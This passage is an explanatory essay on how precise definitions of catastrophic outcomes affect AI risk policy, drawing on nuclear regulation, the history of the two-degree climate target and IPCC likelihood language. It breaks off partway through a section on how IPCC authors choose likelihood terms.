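# How precise definitions of catastrophic outcomes shape AI risk policy and communication

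## What a definition of an unacceptable outcome has to settle

Governments and companies have promised to prevent the worst outcomes of artificial intelligence (AI), which they call "catastrophic", "intolerable", "severe" or "critical". They differ widely in how precisely they define these words. Some give no definition, while California's 2025 law SB 53 specifies a number of casualties and a sum of money. Climate diplomats faced the same choice in 1992, when they pledged in the UN climate treaty to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define "dangerous". The choice may affect who signs an agreement, what the signatories do afterwards and how the public understands the danger.

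Most AI rules of this kind apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators often identify such a model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

### Five questions

Anyone who defines an unacceptable outcome either answers five questions or leaves them to someone else: which harm counts, how much of it is too much, how likely it must be, which indicator shows that the limit is near, and what the rule requires once someone crosses the limit.

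Drafters can define an unacceptable outcome by a harm, which may be deaths, injuries, lost money, poisoned land or the loss of control over an AI system. They can also define it by an event that tends to lead to harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, noted that the probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the probability of the harm. Deciding what probability of the event to tolerate is harder, because how bad the event is depends on what happens next.

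A severity threshold is an amount of harm, such as 1,000 deaths, above which an outcome counts as catastrophic. On its own it gives little guidance, because almost any powerful technology could conceivably cause that many deaths. A risk threshold combines a severity with a probability. Koessler and colleagues cite the example of US aviation regulators, who want the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to be no higher than one in a billion per flight-hour.

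The "per flight-hour" matters as much as the billion. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one such accident is about 1 in 200. If the limit applies to each company separately and ten companies each reach it, the chance in a single year is about 1 in 1,000, assuming their accidents are independent. A drafter who writes "1 in 10,000" without stating the period or whose risk it covers has not defined the limit.

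British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Even this heavily quantified system relies on a vague standard between the two limits, where the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

Regulators cannot directly measure the probability of a mass-casualty accident, so they need an indicator that they can measure. For AI, the easiest to measure is training compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing "systemic risk". Developers can forecast that figure before training starts, but it is only loosely related to danger. A capability threshold is a limit stated as something an AI system can do, such as guiding an untrained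 person through making a biological weapon. Developers can test for that, and it is more closely related to harm, though the same capability is more dangerous where many people want to misuse it and society is poorly prepared. Estimates of the risk itself remain unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies choose risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

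The last thing to settle is the trigger, the action a rule requires when a company crosses a limit. The rule can require the company to stop, add safeguards, run further tests or merely notify its board, so two rules with the same numerical limit can have very different effects. Experts from AI companies, the nuclear and aviation industries and the EU discussed thresholds at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, in a meeting that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) helped convene. The OECD's summary of the discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describes what to do when a developer crosses a threshold as still an open question.

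### Exact on one question, silent on another

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, proposed a guideline that the average frequency of "a large release of radioactive materials" should be below 1 in 1,000,000 per year of a reactor's operation. The commissioners gave a precise limit on frequency but did not say how much radioactivity makes a release large.

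The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes the agency's attempt to define a large release. In 1989 its staff suggested that a large release was one that could cause an early death outside the plant. A year later they proposed to calculate how much radioactivity could do this at a representative site. They then found that any definition they combined with the one-in-a-million frequency would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the NRC's objectives for deaths near a plant. In June 1993 the commissioners allowed the staff to stop working on a definition.

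The policy, unchanged since 1986, also has no goal for contaminated land or lost property, although the staff wrote in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much contamination can matter to a society. The staff turned to quantities that engineers could calculate. They set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year on the chance of core damage, and a limit of 1 in 10 on the chance that the containment then fails. Together, these limits permit containment failure after core damage once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times as often as the guideline permits a large release. Engineers worked to these limits rather than to the better-known guideline. Leaving "large release" undefined did less harm than it might have, because an expert agency with legal authority could replace it with something measurable.

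### Arguments for precision

Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule, because the legislature has decided in advance what it forbids. "Do not drive recklessly" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards whether a driver broke it. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually take more effort to write, while standards usually take more effort to use, because each person must interpret the standard before acting and an adjudicator must interpret it again later. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

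For catastrophes, when a term is defined may matter more than the cost of defining it. Courts can work out what "recklessly" means over thousands of crashes, but working out what "catastrophic" means that way would require catastrophes to happen first. This is a reason to define the outcome itself in advance, though it doesn't rule out standards altogether, since a court can judge whether a company took reasonable precautions without waiting for a disaster.

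Precision also makes it easier to hold someone to a promise. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) treats precision as one of three separate properties of an international agreement, alongside how far it binds the parties and how much authority it gives to third parties such as courts. These properties can substitute for one another. American antitrust law prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a phrase as vague as many in AI policy, but judges have developed a detailed body of law from it. Most international agreements have no such judges, so the states that accept a vague norm mostly interpret it themselves. For example, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty undertook "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, and it is hard to see what would prove that a government had broken that promise.

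Companies can also interpret a vague promise in their own favour. Once a company has finished a model, it has a strong incentive to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argued that this is harder to do if the company set the acceptable level beforehand.

A third argument is that a round number can help negotiators reach agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth has no special merit as a meeting place except that each person can expect the other to think of it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. Negotiators can likewise expect each other to settle on a round number, and can notice when somebody departs from it. The word "dangerous" is too vague for this. Still,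 a focal point only helps people who already want to coordinate, and a government that accepts the number may still dispute its share of the cost.

### Arguments against precision, and for vagueness

The most familiar objection to precise definitions is that fewer governments will sign an agreement that contains them. Abbott and colleagues observed that states may find precise commitments unacceptable where they contest a norm and guard their autonomy, and that vague treaty language is generally deliberate. An exact figure for tolerable AI risk would force governments to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safety and how to treat uncertainty, and they might agree on none of these even if they could all sign a text that says "catastrophic".

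Reluctance can also lead a party to ask for precise definitions. At the 1998 conference in Rome that approved the charter of the International Criminal Court, the US government asked for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" because it did not want the court to have broad authority. A wary party seems to prefer vague duties when it will interpret them itself, but exact ones when somebody else will.

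Another worry is that a precise limit encourages people to go right up to it. Abbott and colleagues come closest to arguing this with an example about drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual. A "drive slowly" sign brings them down to 40, while a limit of 55 has no effect. The example shows that an exact limit can restrain people less than a vague one, but not that drivers speed up to meet a limit. Abbott and colleagues also thought that vague wording usually weakens a rule if nobody independent interprets it. With AI, a limit may instead distort how companies measure risk. Koessler and colleagues warned that a limit on estimated risk gives a company a reason to produce low estimates.

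Numbers also go out of date, some much faster than others. In 1983 the NRC valued preventing radiation exposure at $1,000 per person-rem, a unit of collective dose, and noted at the time that the figure would need adjusting for inflation. A measure of harm, such as a death count, keeps its meaning for decades, while an indicator such as a compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve and developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability.

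Some of the experts in Paris doubted that anyone could set aviation-style probabilities for AI yet, because the systems are new and general-purpose and there are few past incidents. Others replied, according to the OECD summary, that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Indeed, the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a quantitative safety criterion for reactors in 1967, eight years before American regulators had a method for estimating the risk of their own plants. Setting a threshold early can give people a reason to develop ways of measuring the risk, but during those eight years nobody could have said with much confidence whether an American reactor met Farmer's criterion.

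Deliberately vague wording can let parties who disagree sign the same text. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, a term usually credited to Henry Kissinger. In 1967 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution calling for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text omits "the" before "territories" so that one side could read it as some of the territories and the other as all of them, and governments have argued about the missing word ever since. Sometimes the parties do settle the details later. In 1985 states signed a convention on the ozone layer whose commitments were mostly general exhortations, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which was binding and quite precise.

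The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has offered a different account of how people can reach agreement despite deeper disagreements. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how participants in legal disputes agree on a result, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they cannot agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, added the opposite case, in which people who would disagree about particulars agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, and can then adopt a constitution.

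People can agree on a number, such as a temperature or a death toll, without agreeing on why it is the right one, just as they can share the word "catastrophic" and disagree about which cases it covers. Only the second kind of agreement supports keeping definitions vague. If agreement works this way, a precise definition need not reduce the number of signatories, as long as nobody insists on settling the reasons for the number.

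### Three predictions

We can test these arguments against the history of climate and AI policy. If the arguments are right, negotiating parties will agree on vague wording sooner than on exact wording, and more of them will agree to it. Once they have agreed on a number, they will argue less about the aim and more about who must do what.

An exact limit is likely to change the targets that governments and companies set only if it comes with an indicator they can measure and a trigger with consequences they want to avoid. When a limit does change their targets, they will probably aim just inside it and seldom well below it.

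The public is likely to remember a number better than a phrase and to agree more closely on what it refers to. People are also likely to mistake the number for a sharp line between safety and disaster. If they are given only a word like "dangerous", readers will probably each decide for themselves how much harm it means and assume that everyone else has the same amount in mind.

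## From "dangerous" climate change to two degrees, 1988 to 2010

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. Its objective, set out in Article 2, is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations "at a level that would prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", where "anthropogenic" means caused by humans. Under the article's only other sentence, governments are to reach this level within a period that lets ecosystems adapt naturally, keeps food production out of danger and allows economic development to continue sustainably (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*).

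Article 2 names an indicator, the concentration of greenhouse gases, but gives no value for it. It lists some things to protect but doesn't specify an amount of harm, a probability or a trigger. Its conditions can also conflict. Coral reefs need slow warming, which means cutting emissions fast, but a government that wants rapid growth can cite the third condition as a reason to cut them gradually.

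### Why the drafters left the number out

Experts had proposed numbers before the treaty talks began. *Article 2 of the UNFCCC* (Oppenheimer and Petsonk, 2005) reconstructs the drafting from the negotiating record and interviews with some of the people involved. At a 1988 conference in Toronto, participants called on industrial countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005, a figure based on what seemed politically and economically feasible. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a panel set up by two UN agencies and an international scientific council, based its limit on harm instead. It considered how fast forests and coastlines could adjust and proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. After considering other impacts, including coral reef damage, experts added a ceiling of one or two degrees on total warming.

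The Dutch government took up this approach. At a ministerial conference in Noordwijk in 1989, it proposed keeping climate change within "tolerable limits" and asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, to report on how to do so. Most negotiators accepted this, but some wanted an assurance that economies would not suffer. The resulting declaration contained all three conditions that later appeared in Article 2, in nearly the same words.

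The phrase about "dangerous" interference came from a conference in Geneva in 1990, where the Austrian delegation introduced the climate treaty's long-term objective. The Austrians had worked on the ozone treaties, which set no measurable goal for the atmosphere to constrain later talks about interim cuts. They thought this was a mistake and wanted the climate treaty to have such a goal. The treaty included the objective but no number, so nobody could measure progress towards it.

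Oppenheimer and Petsonk write only that the drafters "deferred" the number and the timetable. Cost was probably a major reason. The Noordwijk declaration had already mentioned estimates that stabilising concentrations could require cutting global emissions by more than half. In the treaty, industrial countries promised only to "aim at" returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and the US government insisted that even this be voluntary. It was unlikely to accept a concentration limit that implied halving global emissions when it would not commit to holding its own steady. Some of the politicians involved had also confused stabilising emissions with stabilising concentrations, which takes far deeper cuts.

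The missing number helped several parties. Governments that wanted ecological limits could point to the condition about ecosystems. A former US negotiator recalled that those who wanted to define danger purely in economic terms "lost" when the drafters kept a cost calculation out of Article 2. But the lawyer Daniel Bodansky read the article as neutral between preventing climate change and adapting to it, so a government that preferred to adapt had not clearly lost. Leaving out the number was constructive ambiguity, like the missing "the" in the Security Council's resolution on Israel.

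The governments that feared limits on their own emissions had the most to gain from delay. Ten years later, the developing countries' negotiating group and China still objected to any discussion of Article 2 that might lead to caps on their emissions, and the US government agreed that such discussions were "premature". The countries most exposed to climate change, such as low-lying islands, presumably lost by the delay.

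The ozone treaties suggest that a formal number is not always necessary. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production of ozone-depleting chemicals, a figure they knew was scientifically rather arbitrary. American officials estimated that stabilising the ozone layer immediately would take an 85% cut. But negotiators knew that the ozone hole had first appeared when chlorine in the atmosphere passed roughly 2 parts per billion. They never made that figure an official goal, but they used it as a guide in moving to a mandatory phase-out. They also had two advantages that climate negotiators lacked, because only a few companies made the chemicals and those companies could profit from selling substitutes.

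### Exact targets under a vague objective

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries accepted binding limits on their emissions for 2008 to 2012 that averaged about 5% below 1990 levels. Oppenheimer and Petsonk concluded that negotiators set these limits mainly by what was feasible. The negotiators did not derive them from a level of danger, although some European scientists had promoted a "safe corridor", a range of emissions paths that would keep open the option of limiting warming. The small island states had asked industrial countries for cuts of 20% by 2005. According to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014), the protocol does not mention two degrees, although newspapers at the time linked it to that figure.

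The protocol's effect on total emissions was small. Margaret Beckett, then Britain's environment secretary, put it at 2–3% of projected emissions. The protocol capped only developed countries, which by the early 2000s produced about half of the world's annual emissions, according to *Global Climate Change Governance*, a history from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Opponents complained that Kyoto would not stop global warming, and supporters answered that it was a first step. Governments had not said what level they were trying to reach, so neither side could say how much more needed to be done.

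### Describing danger without defining it

After Kyoto, scientists tried to make "dangerous" more precise without deciding for governments what was acceptable. In 2001 the IPCC sorted the impacts of climate change into five "reasons for concern". These were threats to unique ecosystems such as coral reefs, more extreme weather, harm concentrated in particular regions, net harm worldwide, and abrupt large-scale changes such as the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. A chart showed each as a column that changed from white through yellow to red as the temperature rose, and it became known as the "burning embers" diagram.

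The IPCC considered defining danger to be outside its legal mandate. IPCC (2007) later split the interpretation of Article 2 into a scientific assessment of which impacts are associated with which levels of warming and a "normative evaluation by policy-makers" of which impacts are significant enough to count. This division protects scientists from accusations of making policy, but it gives policy-makers no way to choose between the five columns.

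Oppenheimer and Petsonk used two impacts to show why the choice is hard. The loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet might do the most harm in the long run, and all countries would suffer from it. But estimates of the local warming needed to cause it ranged from about 2 to 10°C, and it might begin in a century or in several millennia. Mass bleaching of coral reefs was already happening, but the economic damage fell mostly on tourism and fishing in certain places. Governments might agree most easily on the biggest and least reversible danger, or on the most certain and immediate one, and these are seldom the same. Oppenheimer and Petsonk found that specific examples of dangerous change suggested limits anywhere from 1 to 4°C.

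Another difficulty is deciding whose sense of danger counts. *Defining and experiencing dangerous climate change* (Suraje Dessai and colleagues, 2004) contrasted danger as experts define it, from outside, with danger as people perceive or experience it. A coastal family that has lost its home to a flood may feel in danger at a temperature that experts do not yet consider dangerous. Any single global limit therefore looks more like a compromise between people in very different situations than a measurement. Oppenheimer and Petsonk noted that nobody had yet brought such social research into the discussion of specific targets.

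Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, asked scientists, "What level of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere is self-evidently too much?" More than 200 people from about 30 countries met in Exeter in February 2005 to discuss the question. *Avoiding Dangerous Climate Change* (Schellnhuber, Cramer and colleagues, 2006) collects the results, and its preface explains that the conference did not try to identify a single level because doing so requires value judgements. Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, told the meeting that "what is dangerous is essentially a matter of what society decides", and that society would have to ask "dangerous for whom" and "dangerous by when".

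The scientists could supply only conditional statements. One group reported, for example, that in 5% of its model runs the Greenland ice sheet would melt completely even if carbon dioxide stabilised at 450 parts per million, eventually raising the sea by about seven metres. This left open Blair's question of whether a 5% chance of such melting is "self-evidently too much". At Gleneagles later that year, the leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial economies, agreed on the need for "substantial cuts" in emissions, a phrase no more exact than "dangerous".

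### A probability distribution for "dangerous"

In a 2004 article in *Science*, Michael Mastrandrea and Stephen Schneider made the most explicit attempt to quantify "dangerous". They read off the temperature at which each of the five columns in the burning embers diagram turned red. They assumed that each red column added 20 percentage points to the probability that the world as a whole would regard the change as dangerous, so warming that turned three columns red would have a probability of 60%.

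Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005), in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, restated the result. The median threshold for danger was 2.85°C above temperatures at the time, with a 90% interval from 1.45°C to 4.65°C. The world had already warmed by about 0.7°C, so the median is roughly 3.5°C above pre-industrial levels.

The 2004 article then compared this distribution with one for how much the world would actually warm, to estimate the probability that warming would exceed the level at which danger begins. That probability depends heavily on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which the IPCC had long put between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. Under middling assumptions, the probability of dangerous interference was about 45% with minimal controls on emissions, and nearly zero with the climate policy that the article's economic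 model calculated to be optimal.

The result depended heavily on the choice of weights. In the 2005 article Schneider and Mastrandrea also modelled the view of somebody, such as a conservation biologist or a small island state, who cares only about unique and threatened systems. This time they centred the distribution on the point where the column turned orange instead of red, and the median fell to 1.2°C above temperatures at the time. For somebody who worries only about abrupt global changes, the median was 4.15°C.

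The European Union had by then adopted a limit of two degrees above pre-industrial levels, or about 1.3°C above temperatures at the time. On the equally weighted average of these distributions, that limit is below the bottom of the 90% interval, so the chance that danger begins before the limit is under 5%. On the island state's distribution the chance is a little over half, so whether the limit is very cautious or reckless depends on whose harm counts.

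Schneider and Mastrandrea asked readers to take the method seriously but not the numbers, which came from a very simple climate model. They assumed equal weights to demonstrate the method, and the colours in the diagram reflected the judgement of IPCC experts. The method was still useful because a government that disliked the result could say which weight it would change. However, it did not establish how high a probability of danger to accept, which a government must decide to have a risk threshold.

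### Where two degrees came from

The two-degree limit that governments eventually adopted had a much more casual origin. *Three Views of Two Degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traced it to the economist William Nordhaus. In papers from 1975 and 1977, he suggested keeping the effects of carbon dioxide within the normal range of long-term climatic variation. He wrote that warming of "more than 2 or 3°" above the average at the time would exceed anything in the last several hundred thousand years. He offered no data for this and called his way of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory". In 1979 he wrote that he was not certain he had "even judged the direction of the desired movement in carbon dioxide correctly".

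The figure reappeared in a 1990 report that the Stockholm Environment Institute published for the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Nordhaus had proposed staying within a natural range, but the Stockholm report described two degrees as an upper limit beyond which the risk of grave damage to ecosystems would rise rapidly.

In 1995 the German government's advisory council on global change calculated how much warming was tolerable. It estimated that the highest global average temperature of the last interglacial period was 16.1°C and added half a degree of tolerance, which gave a maximum of 16.6°C. The global average was then 15.3°C, so a further 1.3°C of warming was tolerable. Adding the 0.7°C that had already occurred gives a limit of two degrees above pre-industrial levels. This limit depends on the size of the tolerance. With none, the same arithmetic gives 1.5°C, and with a full degree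 it gives 2.5°C.

The council published this for the first conference of the treaty's parties, which Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, chaired in Berlin. Jaeger and Jaeger credit the council, especially its later chairman Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, with persuading her. In 1996 the EU's environment ministers declared that global average temperatures should not rise more than two degrees above the pre-industrial level.

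By 2005 EU officials were also arguing that the benefits of the limit outweighed its costs. Jaeger and Jaeger checked this against the figures the officials had quoted. By those figures, tightening the limit from 2.5 to 2 degrees would avoid damage worth about 0.5% of world output in 2100 and cost about 0.07%. If so, two degrees was much too loose, and the best limit would have been one degree or even half a degree. Under other assumptions about how to value future losses, the best limit could be above two degrees.

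The number stayed the same while its justification changed three times. Sunstein thought people reach agreement on particulars this way, by settling a result without settling the reasons for it. *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) traces the target to heuristics, or rules of thumb, that scientists and economists had developed since the 1970s. A rule of thumb can be a good basis for policy, but governments came to describe this one as science. In 2009 the leaders of the G8 recognised "the scientific view" that warming ought not to exceed two degrees, and the Copenhagen Accord repeated the phrase that December. The parties at Copenhagen took note of the accord without adopting it. A year later, at Cancún, they wrote two degrees into a formal international agreement for the first time and included a reference to the 1.5°C that small island states wanted (MIT Climate Portal).

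*A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that no scientific assessment had ever defended or recommended a particular target. Neither politicians nor scientists felt obliged to justify two degrees, because politicians treated it as a scientific finding and scientists treated it as a political decision.

### What changed once there was a number

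Governments took less than two years of formal talks to agree on "dangerous" and another 18 years to agree on two degrees. This fits the expectation that vague wording is agreed sooner. Nearly all governments eventually accepted two degrees, so the delay doesn't show that fewer will accept an exact figure. But the limit applied to the temperature of the whole planet and required nothing in particular of any one country. With that aim more or less settled, the dispute moved to what each country must do, and at Copenhagen governments could not agree on national commitments to cut emissions or on compensation for climate damage.

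The two-degree limit did make it possible to calculate how far countries' pledges fell short, which they couldn't do when the goal was only to avoid "dangerous" climate change. Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted since the industrial revolution, so any temperature limit implies a maximum total, or carbon budget. Knutti and colleagues reported that emissions at the current rate would use up the budget for two degrees in about 30 years. The cheapest ways of staying within it required cutting emissions by about 50–80% between 2010 and 2050. At their 2012 conference in Doha, the treaty's parties noted "with grave concern the significant gap" between what countries had pledged and what two degrees required.

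The pledges did not come close to meeting the limit, so the risk that a limit tempts people to go right up to it was hardly the problem. Knutti and colleagues judged in late 2015 that the world was still on a path that could lead to 3–5°C of warming by 2100.

The limit was also less exact than it looked. The "pre-industrial" baseline could mean 1750, before global temperature records began, or the late nineteenth century, when records were available. Governments had not said whether warming could temporarily exceed two degrees, or how sure of success they wanted to be. The budget that lasts 30 years, for example, gives a chance of just over 66% of staying below two degrees.

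### The case for two degrees and the case against

Jaeger and Jaeger defended the target without claiming that catastrophe begins at two degrees. One risk they considered was the breakdown of an Atlantic current system that warms northern Europe. Experts' estimates of the probability of a breakdown within the century ranged from 0 to 80%, and computer simulations suggested that keeping warming below 2.5°C would prevent it. Long-term sea-level rise seemed to require a limit well below two degrees, so neither risk implied a limit of exactly two.

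They argued that two degrees works as a focal point, in Schelling's sense. Many European cities have a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, not 47 or 53. No theory shows that 50 is optimal, but a city can adopt it, see what happens and change it later. They thought two degrees was a much better focal point than 1.5. They also argued that the likelihood of exceeding the limit was not a reason to reject it, just as speeding is not a reason to reject speed limits.

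The comparison between two degrees and a speed limit is weaker than it seems, as Jaeger and Jaeger partly conceded. A speed limit applies to each driver, and the police can fine those who break it, but the two-degree limit doesn't specify how much each country may emit. Each country may also be better off if the others cut emissions and it does not. Jaeger and Jaeger disputed this view of the economy. They argued that the world economy could settle into either a high-emission or a low-emission state and that, as a study of Germany had suggested, a country that moved first need not become poorer. If they are right, a shared limit can help countries move together, but it does little if cutting emissions is a sacrifice that each country would rather leave to others.

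The political scientist David Victor and the space physicist Charles Kennel made the best-known case against the two-degree target in *Nature* in 2014, arguing that it was no longer feasible and that governments should drop it. Victor told National Geographic that the target had become "a combination of fantasy and irrelevance". He said it forced people to keep pretending and drew attention to a number poorly connected to the damage humans were doing. He and Kennel wanted governments to track several "vital signs" of the planet, including the heat stored in the oceans.

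Defenders of the target replied that it was incredibly difficult but not impossible to meet, and that it was a useful guide for government policy, according to a summary on the investment website InvestSmart. Victor and Kennel have a valid point about feasibility that the speeding analogy does not address: a target that everyone privately considers hopeless stops working as a focal point, even if it remains physically possible.

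Their choice of indicators is more doubtful. Knutti and colleagues, who were also critical of the target, compared the alternatives and concluded that global temperature was the best quantity to limit. The oceans take up more than 90% of the extra heat, but good records of ocean heat are short, and the deep ocean warms centuries after the surface. Oppenheimer and Petsonk had earlier preferred greenhouse gas concentrations, the indicator in Article 2, because they fluctuate less than temperature and change before it does, which gives governments earlier warning. But Knutti and colleagues observed that the climate would keep changing for decades after concentrations stabilised.

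The EU's experience also supports defining the limit as a temperature rather than a concentration. In the 1990s the European Commission informally paired two degrees with a concentration of 550 parts per million, but later studies showed that this concentration would probably lead to considerably more warming. A government with a two-degree target could keep it and revise the concentration, without the renegotiation that a target of 550 parts per million alone would have required.

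Knutti and colleagues objected more to what people took the number to mean. They wrote that the public perceived two degrees as a safe limit identified by scientists, although they gave no survey evidence for this. The climate researchers who write the blog RealClimate (2009) had warned against that reading, saying that even two degrees could bring droughts and storms severe enough to challenge civilised society. Knutti and colleagues reported that the number of very hot days increases about six-fold with one degree of warming and more than 20-fold with two. "Two degrees doesn't equal dangerous, it's a continuum", the climate scientist Nigel Arnell said in Carbon Brief's *Scientists weigh in on two degrees target for curbing global warming*, though he wanted to keep the target. Two degrees also sounds small to anyone who thinks of the weather, so the number may falsely reassure some people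 and leave others unmoved.

### Why emissions alone cannot settle the question

Knutti and colleagues called the target "ineffective in triggering the required emission reductions". Emissions had kept rising, but the paper's data ended in 2013, only three years after Cancún. Power stations last for decades, so most emissions in those years came from equipment that predated the limit. Total emissions also do not show what would have happened without a target. They would still have risen if the target had led some governments to cut their emissions a little while other economies grew quickly on coal.

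Falling emissions would be just as hard to interpret. Beckett said at Exeter that Britain's emissions had fallen by about 14% between 1990 and 2003 while its economy grew by 36%. The EU, which Britain belonged to, adopted the two-degree limit in the middle of that period. But much of the fall came from power companies replacing coal with gas, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway.

A better test would compare governments that had adopted the limit with similar governments that had not. The EU adopted it 13 years before the G8 did, but European countries also differed from the others in wealth, fuels and public opinion, and had binding Kyoto targets in the later years. After Cancún, almost no governments remained outside the agreement for comparison. Even good evidence that emissions did not respond to the limit would not show whether the number or the missing trigger was the reason.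 Up to 2010, governments had never tried an exact limit together with binding duties derived from it. Kyoto's binding duties for industrial countries were not derived from any level of danger. Cancún's temperature limit came with only voluntary pledges, and no government had to act when the pledges fell short.

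## The climate panel's likelihood terms and how readers understood them, 2000 to 2014

The carbon budget for two degrees gave only about a two-in-three chance of staying below the limit. The IPCC calls an outcome with at least that probability "likely", and it often reports probabilities in such words. This works only if readers attach roughly the same probabilities to the words as the IPCC does.

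### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence officials reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, as Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, said he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the planner, whose staff had, like him, assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording without noticing that they understood it differently. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

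Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first attached odds to eleven expressions, but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them. They then started from the odds instead and settled on five bands. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, "chances about even" meant 50%, "probably not" meant 30%, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%. They reserved the unmodified word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

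Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", complained that he was giving language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would never absorb the definitions, however carefully writers followed them. Kent admitted this and wrote that he deplored it. He gave up on printing the table in the back of every estimate. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

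### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC had the same problem as Kent, but with many more authors, from disciplines with different habits. In its first report, only the group working on physical science used any language for uncertainty, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the panel edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000. They asked how to stop people from treating slight disagreements among scientists as if the whole subject were speculation, in a passage quoted in *Reducing Doubt About Uncertainty* (Moss, 2011). Authors adapted the advice chapter by chapter, and the group that assessed ways of cutting emissions did not adopt it. The next guidance, in 2005, still let each of the three working groups choose its own approach.

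An outside review in 2010 recommended a single approach. Later that year, a team led by Michael Mastrandrea, who had worked with Schneider on quantifying "dangerous", provided one in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The note set out two scales, which the panel used for its fifth and sixth assessments.

The climate panel's likelihood scale uses calibrated likelihood terms, which are words that a published table matches to ranges of probability. American intelligence analysts now have an official scale too, in a directive known as ICD 203, and British analysts have one called the probability yardstick.

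| IPCC term | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 95–99% ("almost certain") | 95–100% ("almost certain") |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 80–90% ("highly likely") |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 45–55% ("roughly even chance") | 40–50% ("realistic possibility") |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
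| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 10–20% ("highly unlikely") |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 1–5% ("almost no chance") | 0–5% ("remote chance") |

IPCC authors may also use "extremely likely" for 95–100%, "more likely than not" for anything above 50%, and "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%.

The IPCC's probability bands overlap, whereas the American bands meet at their edges and the British ones have small gaps between them. An outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors can therefore state a minimum probability without a maximum, which suits findings where they are sure the probability is at least 66% but unsure how much higher it is. In ordinary conversation, though, someone who says "likely" instead of "very likely" seems to mean that the stronger phrase would be wrong. The British scale also includes "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase that Kent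 wanted to ban.

IPCC authors express their confidence in a finding on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". They choose the level by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. These levels are not probabilities. A person can give a 50% chance with very high confidence for heads in a coin toss, and with very low confidence for either side in a sport they have never watched. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore told authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know.

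### How authors choose a term

Mastrandrea and colleagues worried that a group of experts tends to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. The authors then rate the evidence and agreement. What they do next depends on how much they know about the quantity in question:

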